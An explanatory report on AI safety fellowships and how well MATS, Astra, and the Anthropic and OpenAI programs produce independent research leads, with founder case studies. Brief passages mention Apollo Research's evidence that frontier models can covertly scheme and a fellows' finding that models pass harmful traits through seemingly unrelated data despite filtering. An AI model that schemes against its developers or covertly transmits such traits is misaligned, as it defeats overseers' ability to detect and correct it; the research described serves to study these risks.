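# Programs designed to produce independent AI safety research leads

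## What a research lead does and what a program can supply

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through goals their developers never intended or through misuse by the people who operate them. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, reports that about 300 people worked on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI in 2022. Many newcomers now enter through fellowships, which are short funded programs in which an established researcher supervises a project. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) runs one of the best known. It describes the main phase as ten to twelve weeks of full-time research with one or more mentors, and by August 2026 it counted over 630 researchers who had come through its programs.

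A fellowship of that kind teaches someone to do research in the field. A smaller set of programs aims to produce people who can also pick a direction, raise the money for it and guide the work of others. Such a person is usually called a research lead.

### Four tests of a research lead

The term comes from career advice. Charlie Rogers-Smith (2022), in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, adapted it from a guide by the alignment researcher Rohin Shah. In his description, leads add value mainly by choosing and leading good projects, contributors add value mainly by executing projects quickly, and each needs some of the other's skill. 80,000 Hours describes the lead's job as proposing projects, managing a team and setting direction. Both descriptions mostly fit jobs in existing organizations, where someone else has found the money, so anyone trying to produce *independent* leads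 also has to account for funding.

So a research lead is a researcher who chooses the questions, secures the resources and directs the work of at least one other person, without a senior researcher setting the direction. The senior researcher in question is usually a mentor, meaning someone who proposes or approves a fellow's project and advises on it. Four tests follow:

1. Does the person choose the questions, and not only the methods for answering someone else's?
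2. Does the person control the resources, such as salaries and computing power?
3. Does the person direct the work of at least one other researcher?
4. Would the work continue if the original mentor withdrew?

A strong engineer on an AI company's safety team may write the code that runs a dozen experiments and still not be a research lead. A senior scientist decides what the experiments are for, the company allots the computing power, and if the scientist left, a successor would assign the engineer new work. She fails all four tests, though she might pass the third in a summer when she supervises an intern. She may still be more valuable to the team than most leads would be, and she may yet become one. Rogers-Smith notes that engineers sometimes move gradually into leading research, though the job leaves less time for research than a doctorate would.

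A solo grantee might have twelve months of salary from a foundation, a research question of his own, and little contact with his old mentor. He passes the first and fourth tests, passes the second on a small scale until the money runs out, and fails the third because nobody works with him. A looser definition would include him. *Measuring researcher independence using bibliometric data* (van den Besselaar and Sandström, 2019) reports that the US National Academies define an independent investigator as someone who is free to define a problem and choose how to attack it, even if that person works alone or without separate funding. The stricter definition suits programs that justify their cost by saying that their graduates will create places for other researchers.

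The manager of an eight-person team hires, plans, gives feedback and has a budget, but he carries out a research agenda written by the organization's founder. He clearly passes the third test, partly passes the second and fails the first. If the founder left, the manager would have a well-run team but no questions of his own for it to pursue. If he gradually starts to change the questions, and the founder lets him, he becomes a lead even if his title stays the same.

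The founder of a three-person group may not be an independent research lead, even though she developed her idea in a fellowship, raised her own money and hired two people, and so seems to meet every criterion. Her former mentor might sit on the board and approve each project, or all the research questions she pursues might turn out to be his.

Van den Besselaar and Sandström tried to measure that second possibility for academics. They compared a researcher's publications with those of the former doctoral supervisor, using four quantities: how central the supervisor is in the researcher's co-author network, how far the supervisor belongs to one separate clique in that network, the share of the researcher's papers written without the supervisor, and the share of the researcher's topics on which the supervisor does not work. This last share counts double in the final score, and a topic is a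 cluster of papers that cite the same literature. They tried the measure on two pairs of productive researchers. In the first pair, the one who became a full professor had written 83 percent of his papers without his supervisors, and they did not work on 43 percent of his topics. His counterpart published about as much and was cited more, but her figures were 4 percent and 14 percent, and she left for industry.

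One researcher in the second pair published a quarter of their papers without their supervisors, but the supervisors were involved in every topic the researcher worked on. Counting papers without the supervisor, a criterion that the European Research Council has used for its starting grants, would have missed this. Looking at topics has limits too, because four people whose career outcomes were already known cannot show that the measure predicts anything, and it needs about a decade of publications. A program judging a fellow after six months can still ask which of the fellow's topics the mentor was not already working on.

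### Why funders and programs think leads are scarce

People in the field had long said that AI safety lacked research leadership more than anything else. In the winter and spring of 2024, a MATS team (forum user yams, Jones and colleagues) investigated this claim. Their *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* is based on 31 interviews, each 30 to 120 minutes long, with senior researchers, heads of organizations, funders, policy experts and others. The interviewees were anonymous and the team reported a summary of their consensus, so readers mostly cannot tell how many people held a given view.

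The study sorted researchers into three types. Connectors are conceptual thinkers who link theory to experiment and originate new directions. Iterators are strong experimenters who run quick cycles of trial and revision. Amplifiers know enough of the science to be useful researchers but are strongest at managing people and projects or communicating results. The types overlap, and the study predicted that they would converge with experience.

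Employers mostly wanted iterators. Safety teams at the largest AI companies ranked them first and amplifiers second. Organizations with fewer than ten staff wanted iterators and then machine-learning engineers, while those with ten to thirty ranked amplifiers first. Hardly anyone wanted connectors, because a small organization typically forms around one connector's vision and doesn't need a second. Funders of independent researchers similarly said they had plenty of talented applicants and would have preferred more proposals on a few established directions to many speculative new agendas. Yams and colleagues concluded that the claimed leadership shortage was real mainly at mid-sized organizations, and that even there soft skills often mattered more than high-level insight.

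A reader of the study objected that asking existing organizations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. This is a good objection, because vacancies measure what employers lack, and a lead who founds a new group fills no vacancy. The authors replied that they had deliberately said little about what new organizations would need. *AI safety undervalues founders* criticizes the funders' caution about new agendas. It argues that many promising agendas could absorb more people, and that if good ideas really were the constraint, the sensible response would be to back more long shots.

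The follow-up put even more emphasis on leads. John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025, for a synthesis meant to guide programs in 2026. It is, by its own description, "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study", and it included fewer governance interviews than technical ones. Its main finding was that technical organizations had many talented junior candidates but too few senior people to train them. Each senior researcher can supervise only so many before quality drops, and extra money does not remove that limit. Employers therefore hired people who needed almost no supervision, and relied on trusted colleagues' recommendations to find them.

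Iterators were still most in demand, but a majority of the technical organizations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over more of the daily work of running experiments. Teichman added that, for the field as a whole, producing people who set agendas may be worth more than producing staff for existing ones. He called research taste perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate. It is the ability to spot promising directions, scope a project sensibly and set priorities without constant guidance.

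The evidence for a shortage of people who can supervise or manage is stronger than the evidence for a shortage of people who choose new research questions. Employers in both rounds reported the first shortage from direct experience. The second is mostly a forecast, and when a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, MATS answered that it had not expressly checked. MATS also selected the interviewees and runs programs that address the shortages they described. The distinction matters when designing a program because the best candidate for supervising eight people on a settled agenda may be a poor candidate for inventing one.

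Others argued in 2026 that the larger gap was outside research. They said the hardest people to find were generalists who could run programs, operations and whole organizations, and that the existing fellowships steered nearly everyone towards research. Some of them were launching their own program for generalists.

### What a would-be lead may lack

Researchers may fail one or more of the four tests because they lack time, judgment about which problems matter, a visible record, money, an institution, or management skills. MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation*, which describes the three tracks of a program for experienced researchers, has a similar list and asks applicants to name their main hurdle. People who know too little about where they could be useful, or have no record in AI safety, should consider the Bridge track. Anchor is for those who want years of independent work on one line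 of research, and Incubation is for those starting a new one. Applicants whose main hurdle is funding or computing power should consider a grant.

A research agenda is a connected set of questions that takes years and more than one project to answer, with a stated reason why answering them would reduce risk. An extension is a further funded period after a fellowship's main phase, with less mentor contact and more freedom. At MATS, extensions last six to twelve months, and roughly 80 percent of the fellows who applied in recent cohorts got one.

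A residency is a funded position, from several months to two years, for an experienced researcher pursuing their own direction. MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk* describes a residency that lasts 6 to 24 months and offers $155,000 to $285,000 a year, no preset cap on computing power, and outside advisors who are "a resource, not a line of oversight". A resident can pass the first test on the first day but still depends on others for resources. According to MATS's *A program built around impact, held to a consistent standard*, residents submit evidence of progress at the end of each research block, typically twelve weeks, and a panel of staff and advisors reviews it to decide what support should follow.

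A research manager helps researchers plan, keep to milestones, write up their work and handle career questions, but doesn't set the scientific direction. An incubator helps people start an organization, typically by matching co-founders and giving advice, introductions and early money. An open grant call is a funder's public invitation to propose work in stated areas. Seed funding is the first money that lets a new group start.

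| What is missing | How the lack shows | Program that supplies it | What that program leaves undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | A promising direction that outlasts the fellowship or competes with a job | Extension for months; residency for up to two years | Money once the period ends |
| Judgment about problems | Good work on assigned projects, no convincing answer to "what next?" | Mentored fellowship followed by an extension; residency with advisors for senior people from other fields | Proof that the judgment holds up without the mentor |
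| A visible record | Ability that no funder or employer in the field can yet see | Fellowship, including those at AI companies; residency for people with a record elsewhere | Freedom to choose the questions, which the mentor often shapes |
| Money | A plan and a record, but no salary or computing power | Grant to an individual; open grant call or seed funding for a group | Advice, colleagues and practice in managing |
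| An institution | Nobody to employ staff, hold funds or provide colleagues | Residency as a temporary home; incubator for a new organization | A permanent home, or the daily work of running one |
| Management skill | No experience of hiring, giving feedback or planning other people's work | Training and coaching for first-time leads, with a research manager's support | The choice of scientific direction |

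Most candidates will fit more than one row, and the order in which a program fills the gaps matters. If candidates get funding before they have developed judgment, they can spend a year on a question that nobody needed answered. Those who have judgment but no institution tend to become solo grantees.

A program can also meet its own goals without producing research leads. MATS recommends its Anchor track to people who want to scale their ideas "without becoming a manager". That may be an excellent use of a gifted researcher, but funders who want more people who can supervise others probably won't get many from this track.

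Of the skills a research lead needs, management is the one that research training covers least. In *Launching an independent research laboratory in a digital era*, Rabinak (2026) writes that new heads of university laboratories spent their doctoral and postdoctoral years learning to design experiments, analyze data and write papers. They spent far less time learning to hire and mentor people, manage collaborations or plan a research program over many years. She suggests letting trainees take part in hiring, budgeting and grant writing before they have to do these things alone. Her article is a perspective piece, not a survey, but the gap she describes is close to the one that growing AI safety organizations reported in 2024.

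Judgment is harder to supply than anything else in the table. People traditionally develop it during a doctorate, which takes years, and 80,000 Hours says that the vast majority of research leads have one. But Rogers-Smith's guide mentions ten people without doctorates who, in April 2022, were doing a lead's work and seemed clearly worth funding. He thinks guidance from a great researcher and the chance to practice in a good environment matter most, and a doctorate is the most common way to get both.

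No fellowship of ten or twelve weeks can match that, as yams and colleagues acknowledged. The skills take years to develop, they wrote, so much of a program's work is identifying people who have already developed most of them. The interviewees thought experts could reliably recognize connectors only through extended conversations, usually over weeks. Employers told Teichman that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

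## Extending a mentored fellowship until the fellow sets the direction

The simplest response is to extend the fellowship and have the mentor step back. If this works, the fellow gradually takes over decisions the mentor used to make. MATS is the main example, and it has published a detailed account of how one group of fellows did during their extension.

### The steps at MATS

Applicants to MATS first choose one or more of seven broad tracks, such as empirical research, theory, or policy and governance. Those who advance then apply to streams, each of which follows the research agenda of one or more mentors. Depending on the stream, this stage may involve interviews, work tests, coding assessments or writing samples. MATS compares it to applying to PhD supervisors, which is a fair comparison because applicants who pick a stream have already accepted someone else's view of which questions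 matter.

Mentors differ in how much choice they leave to fellows. In a stream on benchmarks for defensive cybersecurity, the mentors assign the direction and promise fellows "significant tactical freedom". At the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit that works on mathematical explanations of neural networks, mentor and fellow choose a project together that suits the center's goals and the fellow's preferences. Mentors from Anthropic pitch projects at the start, and fellows may pitch their own. Fellows try out ideas for about a week and then state their preferences. After that, each project has a primary mentor who makes the main decisions about its milestones. One biosecurity mentor welcomes ideas they have never considered, but still has to agree to them.

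Fellows meet their mentors for at least an hour a week. They traditionally submit a research plan about halfway through and present their work at a symposium at the end. Those who want to continue apply for the extension, which starts about two weeks later. They can spend it in Berkeley, in London or working remotely.

For the ten-week program that began in September 2026, MATS offered a stipend of $5,000 a month, a compute budget of $8,000 a month, and housing, meals and travel. In the extension, the stipend rises to $7,680 a month and the compute budget stays the same. A six-month extension therefore costs up to $94,080 and a twelve-month one up to $188,160, excluding housing support, office space and staff.

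MATS reports that roughly 80 percent of applicants to the extension are accepted, and in its recruitment post for autumn 2026 it says that over 80 percent of all fellows continue. If four in five applicants succeed, the share of all fellows can reach 80 percent only if everyone applies, so a funder should ask how many did. On either figure, the extension is not very selective, so a place in it tells an employer little about whether the fellow can choose a direction.

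In spring 2024, applicants for the extension needed their mentor's endorsement, a research plan that MATS alumni and contractors rated highly, and their own funding. The money generally came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals and small projects, or from Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder now called Coefficient Giving. MATS now includes funding in its offer. Fellows no longer have to worry about a grant decision mid-project, but they also lose some practice at securing resources, the second of the four tests of a research lead.

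A fellow can first take real control of the research question when applying for an extension. The fellow has to propose what to do with the next half year or more, and people other than the mentor can judge the proposal. In 2024, though, a fellow who wanted to leave the mentor's agenda still needed the mentor's endorsement.

According to MATS, almost all of the 2024 fellows applied for the extension because their project had just gained momentum and was far from publishable. They described the main program as a time for exploring and the extension as a time for finishing experiments and writing papers. Many therefore gained control over their schedule and methods but kept the same research question. Others used the freedom differently. Sara Price, for example, valued the extra time to explore independently and work with people from other streams.

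If the mentor is still setting the direction when the extension ends, the fellow has a finished paper but no next research question, and needs an employer or supervisor to supply one. That can be a good result for a team that wants strong experimenters, but it leaves the fellow competing for a limited number of jobs, as many fellows did in 2024.

### What happened after the spring 2024 extension

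That extension, which ran from April 1 to July 25, 2024, was shorter than the current version. Fifty fellows applied and MATS accepted 36, ten more than in the previous round. About 45 percent worked from a shared AI safety office in London, 11 percent from one in Berkeley, and the rest remotely, mostly for visa or personal reasons. Nobody dropped out. Equal shares of fellows said their output fell below, met or exceeded their original goals.

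The extra freedom left some fellows feeling isolated or struggling with motivation, and alumni advised later fellows to plan for mentors who might be much less involved than before. Research managers partly made up for this, and fellows found them more helpful than in the main program, largely because mentors were less involved.

MATS collected answers from 16 fellows near the end of the extension and from 18 about five months later. Its figures on the fellows' outcomes are not all consistent.

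The first discrepancy is in the publication figures. In its summary, MATS wrote that 75 percent of fellows published results in some form, such as a paper, a blog post or a codebase, "of which 57% got accepted to a conference". That would be about 43 percent of all fellows. Later, it wrote that around 57 percent of the whole cohort published a peer-reviewed paper. In a group of 36, these rates would mean roughly 15 and 21 people.

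The placement figures differ too. Most of the percentages match whole numbers of people out of 18, which suggests that MATS calculated them from the follow-up answers rather than the full cohort.

| Situation at follow-up | MATS's summary | MATS's later discussion | People, if out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 33% | 33% | 6 |
| PhD | 22% | 22% | 4 |
| Job at an established organization | 6% | about 17% | 1 or 3 |
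| Building skills in industry, outside safety | 6% | no figure | 1 |
| No employment | 17% | 17% | 3 |
| Co-founded an organization | one person | one person | 1 |

The rows add up to 18 with the higher figure for jobs but fall two people short with the lower one, so the higher figure is more likely to be right, unless MATS used a narrower category in its summary, where it referred to *technical* safety organizations. MATS also put the follow-up at five months after the program in some places and at three in another. It dated the information to early December, a little over four months after the extension ended.

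Among the same respondents, 61 percent were working on AI safety full-time and another 22 percent were doing some safety work. Half the cohort did not reply, and MATS warned that those who did may not represent the rest.

Few people got the job they had planned on. Almost all who answered the exit survey wanted to join an existing organization, and most aimed for a frontier AI company. MATS found no clear case of someone who aimed for such a company and got there. One person did join one, in a technical role unrelated to safety. MATS saw the three unemployed respondents as a sign that it had partly failed to prepare people for life after the program. It mentioned missing backup plans, the difficulty of moving from supervised research to industry, and gaps in skill or experience.

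Very few of the 18 look like research leads. The clearest candidate is the person who co-founded Decode Research, a safety-focused organization. The six independent researchers could choose their own questions, but several people were doing independent research while they looked for a permanent position, and MATS did not report that any of them directed someone else's work. The four PhD students presumably had new supervisors. Some of these people may well lead groups later, since careers take longer than five months to develop, so the figures are better evidence of what fellows do first after an extension than of how many eventually become research leads.

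In the exit survey, at least 60 percent of the 16 respondents were uncertain about their career direction, including which research agendas were most promising. They had by then spent ten weeks in the main program and most of four months in the extension. The extra time had helped them finish their projects, but the survey suggests it hadn't given many of them the judgment to choose what to work on next.

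MATS considered adding more career coaching, soft milestones and regular exchanges between fellows, which would probably help them finish papers and find jobs. A program that mainly aims to produce research leads could also change its extension application, for instance by requiring a research question that the mentor is not already working on.

### The Astra Fellowship

Constellation, a research center in Berkeley that hosts many AI safety organizations, runs the *Astra Fellowship*, which has a similar structure. The fellowship lasts five months and pays $8,400 a month, with about $15,000 a month in compute for each empirical researcher. Fellows have weekly contact with a mentor, and Constellation's staff help with research management, job placement and, for those who want to start something, hiring and fundraising. The cohort that started in January 2026 was scheduled for a main program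 until the end of March and an extension until the end of June.

Constellation states that over 80 percent of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. This is a placement rate, the share of participants who later work in the field, whether or not they lead anything. Constellation does not give the cohort's size alongside this figure or say how many members would have found such work anyway.

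Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean worked with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo during that fellowship, and the scenario they began writing there became *AI 2027*, a widely read account of how advanced AI might arrive. They then co-founded the AI Futures Project. They can reasonably be said to choose questions and control resources, but Kokotajlo, their mentor, is now their colleague there, so it's hard to tell whether the work would continue without him.

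Aryan Bhatt worked with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy. Bhatt credits Shlegeris with teaching him a lot about good research. Bhatt now runs a team at Redwood, so he passes the third test, directing other people's work. Whether he passes the first test depends on how far he can depart from Redwood's existing agenda. Lifland, Dean and Bhatt are all on Astra's list of mentors for 2026, so the program's early graduates have already added to the supply of supervisors, which employers said was short.

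Constellation has since made leadership a more explicit aim. For a strategy and governance stream from September 2026 to February 2027, it wanted people who would "own problems end-to-end" and found new projects. It said organizations consistently told it that even candidates from established safety programs often lacked the level of strategic thinking and initiative that full-time jobs require. Applicants with several years of full-time safety work could take an "independent" route, working without a mentor on a neglected problem of their own. Recent graduates of other fellowships would normally get a mentor. Constellation evidently uses prior experience to judge who can set their own direction, and it does not expect every fellow to start something new.

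### Apollo Research

Apollo Research is probably the organization most closely associated with MATS. It tests AI models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, took part in MATS in the winter of 2022–23 under the mentorship of Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher now at Anthropic. That cohort had 58 fellows and 17 mentors and met online for six weeks and in Berkeley for two months.

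Apollo Research announced its launch in May 2023 with eight starting members. It had some initial funding and estimated that it needed another $1.4 million for the first year. In June it received a startup grant of $1,535,480, according to Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research*. By August, pairs of researchers were leading its work on evaluations and on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), with advice from Hobbhahn and his co-founder Lee Sharkey. So within months of the fellowship, Hobbhahn was choosing questions, controlling a budget and directing other researchers.

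In MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn*, Hobbhahn says that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He explains that founders have to know and trust each other, and that it's hard to find people who have similar research interests and are also pleasant to work with. At MATS, he could watch what others were working on and how they progressed without committing to anything.

This testimonial is on the website of the program it praises, but it has some support. In its announcement, Apollo justified its unusually large starting team partly by pointing out that many members had worked together before, although it did not say where. Hobbhahn made the same argument at greater length in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), a few months after founding Apollo. He suggested that two to five people try working together for about half a year on independent funding, then expand if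 it goes well and disband if it doesn't. He thought programs like MATS were good places for such a trial.

In his essay, Hobbhahn also wrote that he thought people could lead before they had a fully formed agenda. A new group could replicate or extend other people's work for a year while developing its own ideas. He knew many people without leadership experience who he thought could run an agenda for three to ten researchers, though they would make mistakes and grow into the role. He admitted that he was biased because he had just started an organization. He also called independent research a "band-aid", partly because people with families or established careers rarely accept the risk. If he is right, extensions that put fellows on solo projects miss an opportunity to try out founding teams, because six to twelve months is about the length of the trial he recommends for them.

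Other evidence points to Hobbhahn's earlier experience. He was finishing a doctorate in machine learning and had worked on AI forecasting. His website lists an earlier safety project under another supervisor, a grant from Emergent Ventures and a program he founded to connect newcomers with senior AI experts. In July 2022, before MATS, he received $30,103 for nine months of independent safety research alongside his doctorate. The grant record, *Marius Hobbhahn*, lists the founding of Apollo among the outcomes. MATS also lists Apollo among its successes, so adding up the results that different programs report would count it twice.

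It is therefore uncertain what would have happened to the same people without the program. Hobbhahn might well have become a research lead anyway. It's less likely that he would have met the same co-founders as early, and he describes meeting them as the program's contribution. MATS mentions only the main program in his case, so the extension may have played no part.

Apollo has since grown to about three dozen listed staff, with offices in London and San Francisco. Only three of the eight people in its first announcement are still listed. It evaluated OpenAI's o1 model before release in 2024 and published what it calls the first evidence that frontier models can scheme when the situation gives them reason to. Apollo began under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that hosts a new project and manages its money, and expected to leave within six to twelve months. It left in January 2026,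 when it became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social mission (Apollo Research, 2026). It also raised money from investors for a separate product team, which began with tools for monitoring AI coding agents.

### Timaeus

Jesse Hoogland was in the same MATS cohort as Hobbhahn and had the same mentor, but stayed for the extension. According to MATS, his interest in how AI systems develop during training began while he was a fellow. He then helped organize two conferences that led to a research agenda called developmental interpretability. It uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics founded by Sumio Watanabe, to study how structure forms inside a neural network as it learns.

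Hoogland and his colleagues began planning an organization in June 2023 and announced Timaeus that October. Hoogland became executive director, and Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, was research director.

It is a little unclear who chose the questions. MATS credits Hoogland with developing the agenda, but Timaeus wrote at its launch that it was contributing to an agenda Murfet had established. Both may be partly true, since several people can shape an agenda that grows out of conferences. Either way, the question did not come from Hoogland's mentor. Hubinger's stream was about deceptive AI, and Hoogland left it for a mathematical approach in which the expert was someone outside the fellowship. Van den Besselaar and Sandström's measure of topics would detect this kind of departure.

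Hoogland's mentor, Hubinger, was one of four people who led the $142,000 grant that Timaeus started with, and he also became an adviser. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, was another of the four. These ties look mostly harmless because Hubinger was backing work outside his own stream, though such ties can cast doubt on a founder's independence. The fellowship had given Hoogland close contact with people who could judge him and help him get funding.

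Hoogland also calls MATS "the inflection point that set me up to become a technical AI safety researcher". He does not say it taught him to run an organization, and he had already co-founded a health-technology company. Stan van Wingerden, who handled operations and finances, had been chief technology officer of a trading firm, and Murfet supplied the mathematics. MATS brought Hoogland into the field and gave him time to find a direction, but much of what Timaeus needed came from his collaborators.

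In 2024, Murfet and his colleagues reported that they had confirmed key predictions of the theory and applied their techniques to models with billions of parameters. Hoogland and Hobbhahn have both since become MATS mentors.

Timaeus's leaders have moved into a larger organization. Resolution, a non-profit first called Sequent, named Hoogland, Murfet, van Wingerden and a fourth Timaeus colleague as founding team members in its launch announcement. The others came from the alignment team of the UK government's AI Security Institute. An employer profile, Built In Charlotte's *Resolution*, dates the founding to May 2026 and puts the initial funding at $160 million, slightly above the $100 million to $150 million Resolution had said it initially wanted to raise. Resolution aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years.

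The move makes it harder to say who is an independent lead. Resolution plans to have a handful of research directors who report to Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist at the Institute, and have substantial autonomy over research direction, team culture and hiring. A director with that much freedom could pass all four tests in practice, despite having a superior. The announcement did not name the directors, so Hoogland may have more influence than he had at Timaeus or less control over the research questions.

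Resolution also acknowledged that funders were already struggling to spend their money because there were too few experienced researchers for founding teams, and that its own recruiting might make this worse. It has no current plans to hire or develop people who still need substantial mentorship, so someone in Hoogland's position when he joined MATS would have to learn elsewhere. Resolution asked for ideas on how the field could create postdoc-like positions for younger researchers with their own agendas.

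## Running a safety fellowship at an AI company

Researchers who still need mentorship can also get it from an AI company. Anthropic has run a safety fellowship since early 2025, and OpenAI scheduled its first for September 2026. Both pair fellows with senior researchers, much as MATS and Astra do. But a company also has jobs to fill, and many of Anthropic's fellows have gone on to work there.

### How the Anthropic Fellows Program works

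In December 2024, Anthropic invited applications for a pilot in which 10 to 15 fellows would work full-time for six months from mid-March 2025. Its researchers had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators over the previous year, and it wanted to help more people make their "first forays into safety research". The pilot was mainly for mid-career technical professionals changing fields. Anthropic therefore did not set out to produce research leads, so it would be unfair to call the program a failure if few emerge, though funders and fellows may still want to know whether it produces any.

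The program now lasts four months, and several cohorts start each year. Applicants go through a reference check, technical assessments and interviews, and a research discussion. They must be fluent in Python, but they don't need a doctorate, published papers or experience in machine learning. Anthropic cares "much more about your ability to execute on research than your credentials". This opens the program to people whom academic hiring would exclude. It also favors the quick, capable experimenters whom yams and colleagues called iterators, and an applicant could probably get in without showing that they can choose a good research question.

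Mentors then pitch projects, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor. The projects have to fit Anthropic's research priorities, which include scalable oversight (supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors) and model organisms (models that researchers deliberately give a fault to study it). Fellows mostly work with open-source models and public interfaces. In the pilot, Anthropic wanted each fellow to finish with a paper as first or joint first author. It now asks for a public output, such as a paper.

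For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered each fellow a stipend of $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing. This totals roughly $127,000 over four months, not counting office space and the mentor's time. MATS pays a stipend less than a third as large but also covers living costs.

Some projects open up new questions. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and their colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait through seemingly unrelated data. A "teacher" model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. Harmful tendencies spread the same way, even after rigorous filtering, but only if both models shared the same base model. Other projects mostly serve the company's needs. One fellow developed a method for blocking whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's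 safeguards) using only a handful of examples, and Anthropic made it a key component of the safeguards on its more capable models. Anthropic does not say how much of either idea came from the fellows, and the first test of a research lead depends on this.

### What Anthropic's figures count

Anthropic's fellowship results are hard to compare because they cover different groups. In December 2025, Anthropic gave figures for only its first cohort, according to Blockchain News' *Anthropic expands AI fellowship*. A recruitment posting from around the same time referred to "previous cohorts". *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) gave a range for job offers. Anthropic's latest recruitment page covers many more people.

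| Where the figures appeared | Publications | Jobs at Anthropic | Group counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post of December 2025 | 80% published papers | 40% joined | First cohort |
| Posting with a January 2026 deadline | over 80% produced papers | over 40% received an offer | "Previous cohorts" |
| Press article of June 2026 | over 80% produced papers | 25 to 50% received an offer | First cohort for papers, previous cohorts for offers |
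| Latest recruitment page | over 65% published work | over 35% joined | Apparently all fellows for publications, past cohorts for jobs |

If the first cohort had the planned 10 to 15 members, 4 to 6 of them joined Anthropic and 8 to 12 published a paper. In a cohort this small, one or two people could change the percentages a lot. According to the latest page, more than 200 fellows have taken part. If all of them had finished, at least 70 would have joined Anthropic, but the number could be lower because the 200 may include current fellows.

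Current fellows may also explain much of the apparent fall in the publication rate from 80 to 65 percent, since they have had little time to publish. The program has expanded, and Rumage lists five workstreams, including machine-learning systems and reinforcement learning, so some people in later cohorts may not have worked on safety.

The program does well as a route into a company, apparently much better than the MATS extension of spring 2024. But Anthropic doesn't report how many of the former fellows on its teams choose research questions or supervise anyone. It says it has helped many more fellows find full-time safety work at other organizations, without giving a number. Those fellows are probably more likely than the ones it hired to start new research directions outside the company, so data on what they did next would be especially useful.

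### The OpenAI Safety Fellowship

On April 6, OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot safety fellowship that would run for 21 weeks, from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027, although Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) gives the length as six months. Researchers, engineers and practitioners outside the company could apply from fields such as computer science, social science, cybersecurity and privacy. By the end of the program, OpenAI expects each fellow to produce a substantial piece of work, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset.

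The terms of OpenAI's fellowship closely resemble Anthropic's. Fellows receive $3,850 a week and up to $15,000 a month for computing, according to Exame's *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026). They get credits for using OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems. They can work remotely or at Constellation in Berkeley. One Constellation team supports both companies' fellowships and Astra, which shares the workspace and some of the mentors. OpenAI was willing to support several kinds of visas, while Anthropic could not sponsor any for its mid-2026 cohorts.

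Scholars World, a scholarship site that reproduces the application details, lists 16 potential mentors from OpenAI's safety and alignment teams. OpenAI calls the research "independent" but did not say in its announcement who proposes the projects. Selection ends with an interview with potential mentors, so applicants with their own ideas would presumably still need a mentor who liked those ideas.

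OpenAI did not say in April how many fellows it would take. It planned to notify successful applicants by July 25. On its timetable, the first projects would be only about three weeks old in early October 2026, so it is too early for results.

The fellowship also drew some skepticism. OpenAI announced it hours after *The New Yorker* reported that the company had dissolved two teams working on the risks of advanced AI. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* observed that the program has outsiders work on safety at a distance from the company and does not restore its internal capacity.

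### Whether company fellows become research leads

One argument for this design is that fellows can learn judgment from experienced mentors. Anthropic's mentors include Jan Leike, who previously co-led OpenAI's superalignment team. Because fellows mostly use public tools, they also rely on mentors for much of what they learn about a company's current methods. Fellows who are then hired gain access to internal systems and experienced colleagues, and may eventually supervise others.

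Sara Price, who valued the freedom of her MATS extension, was one of Anthropic's potential mentors by early 2026. Although MATS is not a company fellowship, her case suggests that a former fellow can become a supervisor at a company fairly quickly, which would help with the shortage of supervisors.

A fellow who moves from a pitched project to a company team may never have to choose a research question. Anthropic looks for applicants who would be interested in a full-time role there, and says strong performance may show that a fellow would fit in. The fellowship is therefore partly a four-month job trial. Anthropic also says it works as "a single cohesive team on just a few large-scale research efforts" and values this above "smaller and more specific puzzles". A researcher could become very influential there, but any new direction they proposed would compete with existing efforts for staff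 and computing power.

Anthropic's newer fellowships for scientists and philosophers show how useful outside researchers can be to a company's own products. The first group of more than 20 science fellows built evaluations and datasets that now inform Claude's training, according to Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships*. These programs, which pay $100,000 to $167,000 for four months, are separate from Anthropic's safety fellowship, but Anthropic also decides which questions count as priorities there.

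Outside groups also have trouble matching what companies pay. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes companies struggling to keep elite researchers despite offering them enormous pay, prestigious titles and vast computing resources. Most fellows are nowhere near that level, but the stipend and computing budget for one Anthropic fellow come close to the grant that Timaeus used to start its whole organization. The researchers in the Axios article mostly move from one leading company to another, so high turnover does not necessarily bring people to smaller groups.

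Leading a team inside a company can also be precarious. In 2023, OpenAI promised its superalignment team 20 percent of the company's computing power over four years. It dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders left, according to The Next Web, and dissolved its AGI-readiness team that October when that team's leader left. A third team, Mission Alignment, lasted 16 months. The head of such a team directs other people's work, but the company can reassign the staff and the computing power. A former fellow who has been managing people for a year probably lacks the reputation that let Leike, one of the superalignment team's leaders, move to another company.

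Some critics object to the hiring itself, arguing that safety researchers who join AI companies have helped those companies build more capable systems sooner. A funder who agrees would count many of Anthropic's hires as a harm.

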